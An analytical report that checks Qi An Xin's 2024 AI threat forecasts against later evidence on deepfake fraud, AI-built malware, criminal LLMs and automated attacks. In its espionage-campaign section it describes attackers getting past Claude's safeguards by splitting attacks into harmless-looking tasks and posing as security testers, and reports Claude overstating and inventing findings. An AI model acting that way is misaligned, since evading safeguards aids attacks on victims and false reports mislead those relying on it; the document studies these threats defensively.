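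Qi An Xin gives the 3,000% figure on page 10 of its magazine but doesn't credit Onfido until page 23. In its investor notice of 1 March 2024, reported by Gelonghui Finance, the company repeated the figure as a finding of its own report.

The article by 奇欣 appeared in the newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News, and the news site Huanqiu republished it on 18 March. Its headline says that AI deepfake fraud grew "30 times" in 2023, which is arithmetically correct because the Chinese phrase refers to the amount added. The article follows the report's summary closely and includes both percentages, but omits Onfido, DeepPhish and all of the reality verdicts. It lists automated attacks among the threats that had caused serious harm worldwide, although the report's verdict was that they were mostly proofs of concept. The only reservation it keeps is that people tend to overestimate new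 technologies in the short term.

The article may have come from Qi An Xin itself. The byline, 奇欣 (Qi Xin), sounds like a short form of the company's name, and much of the text matches the report word for word. The similar name could be a coincidence, but a company press release would explain both the byline and the matching text.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, then cited both figures on the first page of its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks published that December. Its footnote leads to Qi An Xin's website, and the text does not mention Onfido.

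CAICT made two further changes, probably unintentionally. It cited the figures as evidence that AI risks were having a wider and more severe impact, which a count of detected attempts can't establish. It also shortened the sentence so that "AI-based" clearly applies only to the deepfakes. A reader could conclude that all phishing emails had increased elevenfold, which is a far bigger claim than Qi An Xin's.

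Neither Qi An Xin nor CAICT questions the figures. To check the 3,000% figure, a reader would have to follow CAICT's footnote to Qi An Xin's report, read to the tenth of its twelve threats, and then look up Onfido.

### Later counts of deepfake fraud

Two other companies that sell identity checks, Sumsub and iProov, have published counts. Sumsub's appear in ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency Industry is Targeted Most in Deepfake Frauds* (2024) and in Carrier Management (2024). iProov published one of its counts in *704% increase in face swap attacks reported as use of deepfakes skyrockets* (2024). Vigliarolo reported the other in The Register, a technology news site, and pointed out that iProov sells protection against such attacks.

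| Company | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onfido | Deepfake attempts | 2022 to 2023 | 31 times as many |
| Sumsub | Deepfakes detected | 2022 to 2023 | 10 times as many |
| iProov | Face-swap attacks | First to second half of 2023 | 8 times as many |
| Sumsub | Deepfakes detected | 2023 to 2024 | 4 times as many |
| iProov | Face-swap attacks | During 2024 | 4 times as many |

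All three companies found rapid growth, so Onfido was probably right that there was an increase, but its size is much less certain. Onfido's figure is three times Sumsub's for the same two years. The companies have different customers and detection software, and such differences can change the result a great deal when the starting numbers are small. If Qi An Xin had used Sumsub's figure, its headline number would have been about 900%.

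The growth in deepfakes that Sumsub reported slowed from tenfold to fourfold, but fourfold growth from a larger base can add more cases than tenfold growth from a small one. Sumsub also reported deepfakes as a share of identity fraud attempts, which is easier to interpret. According to Carrier Management, that share was 7% in 2024, compared with 50% for forged documents.

Security Point Break's *Deepfake Injection Attacks Jump 40% as Biometric Fraud Industrializes* (2025) reports a smaller increase for 2025. The article relies on other outlets' coverage, so its figure deserves less weight than the companies' own. All these counts concern identity checks, so they can't be used to update the phishing figure.

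These figures also provide little information about fraud in China. The cases in Qi An Xin's entries on deepfakes and social engineering all come from abroad, and the report gives no Chinese police statistics on face-swap fraud. Qi An Xin left out a Chinese case from SC Media's article, in which criminals bought high-definition photographs of faces, turned them into deepfakes that fooled a government-run face recognition system, and used fake tax invoices to steal the equivalent of $75 million. CAICT cites a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong in February 2024 that involved HK$200 million, or about US$26 million. Individual cases can't show how common such fraud is, but these two do show how much money victims lost, which the 3,000% figure doesn't.

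## Were its judgements on malware and automated attacks right?

Qi An Xin's cautious judgements on malware and criminal LLMs were sound in early 2024, although malware that queries an LLM while running began to appear in real attacks during 2025. Its forecast of fully automated attacks within one or two years was nearly right. By September 2025, AI had carried out most steps of a real espionage campaign, but people still chose the targets and approved the riskiest steps. Nobody outside the company can check its claim about more than ten attacks by state-backed groups.

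### What the report claims about malware

The report's two headline percentages cover deepfake fraud and phishing emails, and it gives no growth rate for AI-made malware. Qi An Xin says that attackers had certainly used ChatGPT to write parts of malicious programs, but that nobody had yet detected the AI-driven malware that people imagine. It adds that most of the visible experiments were taking place in academic circles.

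The imagined version comes from a white paper by the security company ESET, which lists eight abilities AI might give malware, including producing new variants that are hard to detect, adapting to the victim's system, and letting a network of hijacked computers learn together which attacks work best. Qi An Xin calls all of this conjecture.

Two of the report's main examples are proofs of concept. IBM researchers built DeepLocker, which hides inside ordinary software and activates only when it recognises its intended victim, for example by face. In 2023, the security company HYAS built BlackMamba, which uses an OpenAI model to rewrite its malicious part every time it runs, so security software has no fixed code to recognise. A leading security product repeatedly failed to raise an alert. Another company, CyberArk, showed that a similar design was feasible.

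The third example is a January 2023 report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, which reported more than 1,500 references on the dark web and closed forums to using ChatGPT for malware and proof-of-concept code. These references show strong criminal interest, but people who discuss a technique may never use it. Qi An Xin's "certainly" is therefore an inference, though a safe one, because ChatGPT writes ordinary code well and much malicious code looks ordinary until someone misuses it.

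### How the malware verdict has aged

Little had changed a year later. The Hacker News' *Talking about AI* (April 2025) described real offensive uses of AI as relatively rare and DeepLocker as still a proof of concept. As an exception, it mentioned that Rhadamanthys, a malware package criminals can rent, had incorporated AI by October 2024.

The verdict stopped being true during 2025. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced that attackers had begun using new AI-enabled malware in active operations. SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes Google as saying that PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL were the first malware families it had found that use LLMs while running.

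These early specimens were fairly crude. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, which gets part of its code from Google's Gemini model while running. The idea is very similar to BlackMamba's. Google thought HONESTCUE's maker was one person or a small group with limited skill, probably still at the proof-of-concept stage. It also wrote that such experiments had not fundamentally changed the threat.

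AI has affected the people who write malware more than the malware itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, about 560, had used AI to write malware. The figure doesn't measure how much of the world's malware comes from AI, because it covers only accounts banned for misuse.

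Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the most advanced case. A Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions) to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to modify and rebuild it until they no longer did. This produced new variants that are hard to detect, the first item on ESET's list, but the attackers ran the AI themselves rather than building it into the malware. Qi An Xin didn't separate these two uses in its verdict, and a defender who looks only for malware with a built-in model would miss this case.

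### Criminal LLMs

The entry on criminal LLMs begins with WormGPT, which its anonymous seller offered as a ChatGPT without ethical limits, for €100 a month or €550 a year. Qi An Xin says it appeared on the dark web on 13 July 2021. That can't be right, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Trend Micro's February 2024 account dates WormGPT to 2023, and the email security company SlashNext published its well-known account of the tool on 13 July 2023. Qi An Xin probably confused the year with that of GPT-J, the open-source model WormGPT was built on, which came out in 2021.

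A rival product, FraudGPT, went on sale on 22 July 2023 at prices from $200 a month to $1,700 a year. The report also reproduces a table from China's State Information Center that lists six malicious models. One of them, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration by the French company Mithril Security of how someone could tamper with a public model, not a criminal product.

Under "imagination", Qi An Xin compares criminal LLMs to botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that gangs already rent out for spam and other attacks. It reasons that because OpenAI watches for misuse of its models, criminals might adapt open-source ones and rent those out instead. Under "reality", it calls the market immature and the tools' effect impossible to judge. WormGPT and FraudGPT relied on old technology, and their sellers might be cheating other criminals.

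The doubts were justified. Trend Micro had seen only advertisements and demonstration videos for FraudGPT, and reported that WormGPT's makers withdrew it within days because of press attention. The company thought building a criminal LLM might cost too much when criminals could find ways around the limits on public ones.

Criminals did largely take that cheaper route. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* describes a mature underground market for illicit AI tools by the end of 2025, so the rental business that Qi An Xin imagined does exist. But sellers often overstate what their products are. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, advertised as an independent model, ran on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed.

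Other criminals steal access to models. An API key is a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense, and Anthropic described a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. It also found a group that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model and used its software to steal their account details. Qi An Xin expected central control of the best models to push criminals towards open-source ones. Central control lets a provider ban an account, but a criminal with a supply of stolen keys can switch to another account.

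### The claim about state-backed groups

Qi An Xin says its threat intelligence center has attributed more than ten AI-assisted attacks to state-backed APT groups, but it doesn't name the groups or victims or date the attacks. 奇欣's newspaper article repeats the claim without adding any of these details.

The report's closest evidence is a notice that Microsoft and OpenAI published in February 2024. The notice named five groups, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Qi An Xin mentions only "several" state-level groups and leaves out the countries. As a Chinese company with many state customers, it may have preferred not to repeat an accusation against China.

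The notice doesn't support the claim of ten attacks. It describes groups exploring a tool, and Microsoft wrote that it had found no significant attacks using the LLMs it monitored closely.

Whether the claim of more than ten cases is right depends on what counts as using AI in an attack. If asking a chatbot for help with a script is enough, the figure is plausible and may even be too low. If AI had to carry out the attack, the claim would contradict the report's own judgement that automated attacks were mostly proofs of concept. It is also unclear how the center could know. OpenAI can read what hackers type into its models, but a security company normally sees only the resulting emails and malware, which seldom show whether AI helped.

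The center's review of 2024 doesn't establish whether the judgements were right. In its opening summary, Qianxin first lists conventional developments that don't depend on AI. Many gangs, and even some APT groups, were using the Silver Fox trojan because its source code had spread widely. Some ransomware attacks aimed at destruction as well as money. Attackers used zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) less than in 2023, and some turned to firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network.

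### The forecast

The report's clearest prediction is in its entry on automated attacks. Qi An Xin wrote that existing systems, especially fully automated ones, were at an early stage and not stable, robust or adaptable enough for real conditions. But because LLMs combined broad security knowledge with an ability to reason, it predicted that truly usable, fully automated attack systems built on LLM agents would arrive within one or two years, which means by about February 2026.

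The entry's main evidence was a new research project at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. On 6 February 2024, the researchers reported that LLM agents could break into vulnerable websites without human guidance or advance knowledge of the flaw. The older examples, DeepHack (2017) and DeepExploit (2018), were also research projects and used simpler neural networks for automated security testing.

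The prediction was bold for its time. Recorded Future's *Adversarial Intelligence* (March 2024) named targeted deepfakes and influence operations as the most likely misuses of AI that year.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best evidence for the forecast came 19 months after the report. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

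The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and passed them to several copies of Claude. The attackers also posed as employees of a security firm doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

| Stage | What AI did | What people did |
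|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very little | Chose the targets and persuaded Claude to take part |
| Mapping the targets' systems | Nearly everything | Gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours of work in one example | Spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval |
| Moving through the network | Tested which stolen logins worked where | Approved the use of logins and access to sensitive systems |
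| Stealing data | 2 to 6 hours of work in one example | Spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to take |

The attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools and developed little malware. So an attack can be highly automated without using any of the AI-driven malware described in the report's other entry.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. People had to check the results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company still thought such an attack unlikely. Qi An Xin had identified a similar weakness in early 2024, when it wrote that automated systems lacked stability in real conditions.

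Some experts doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that they thought the company had probably exaggerated its claim and played down the human role, and that some suspected the claim was marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* also reported doubts.

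The percentage deserves caution. Anthropic inferred the AI's share from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and it could see only what happened on Claude, so it would have missed any work the attackers did elsewhere, such as planning. The figure also measures the AI's share of the steps, not of the important decisions, which people kept for themselves. But these objections mostly concern how much the humans contributed, and TechRadar itself accepted that AI probably did most of the work.

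Google's evidence from the same period was less dramatic. In February 2026, at the end of the two years, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported growing interest in AI agents but no breakthrough by state-backed groups. It had seen a tool advertised as creating autonomous agents, but no sign of anyone using such abilities in real attacks. That month, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) stressed that attackers typically combine AI with older tools and may use several models. Each company knows most about the misuse of its own models, which could explain much of the difference from Anthropic's account.

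Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on how strictly one reads "fully automated". A usable system that automated most of an attack existed well within the two years, but by Anthropic's own account, no system could yet carry out an attack without people.

### Attacks in 2026

Automation spread quickly after that. In May, another edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, got around two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool.

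The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that their errors had probably interfered. Google thought its discovery of the exploit might also have stopped them. The case is good evidence that AI can help with the hardest part of an attack, but weaker evidence that it can automate attacks reliably.

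Anthropic's September report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Three cases show how far this had gone:

- An affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
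- A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, had agents search for unknown flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. People still took part in the actual break-ins.
- A Russian-speaking criminal ran agents that looked for flaws in live web applications and exploited them without human supervision.

The Russian-speaking criminal's system comes closest to what Qi An Xin predicted. It could find and exploit a flaw on its own, but its operator chose the target, and breaking into a web application is only one part of a larger theft.

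One of the students in the Chinese-speaking case was interviewing at Qi An Xin for a job in offensive cyber operations, but this does not connect the company with the attacks.

Anthropic warned that it had picked the most notable and novel cases, so those cases can't show how common such attacks are. CyberScoop summarised the report as finding that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. That may be too simple, because Anthropic concluded in its June 2026 study of the 832 banned accounts that the most dangerous users now stood out by how they organised AI's work, which is a different skill from writing exploits.

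These attacks also involved weaker models than the best available. In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the rollout of its Mythos model because it feared misuse, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable, its other top model line. The cyber cases in its September report all involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.
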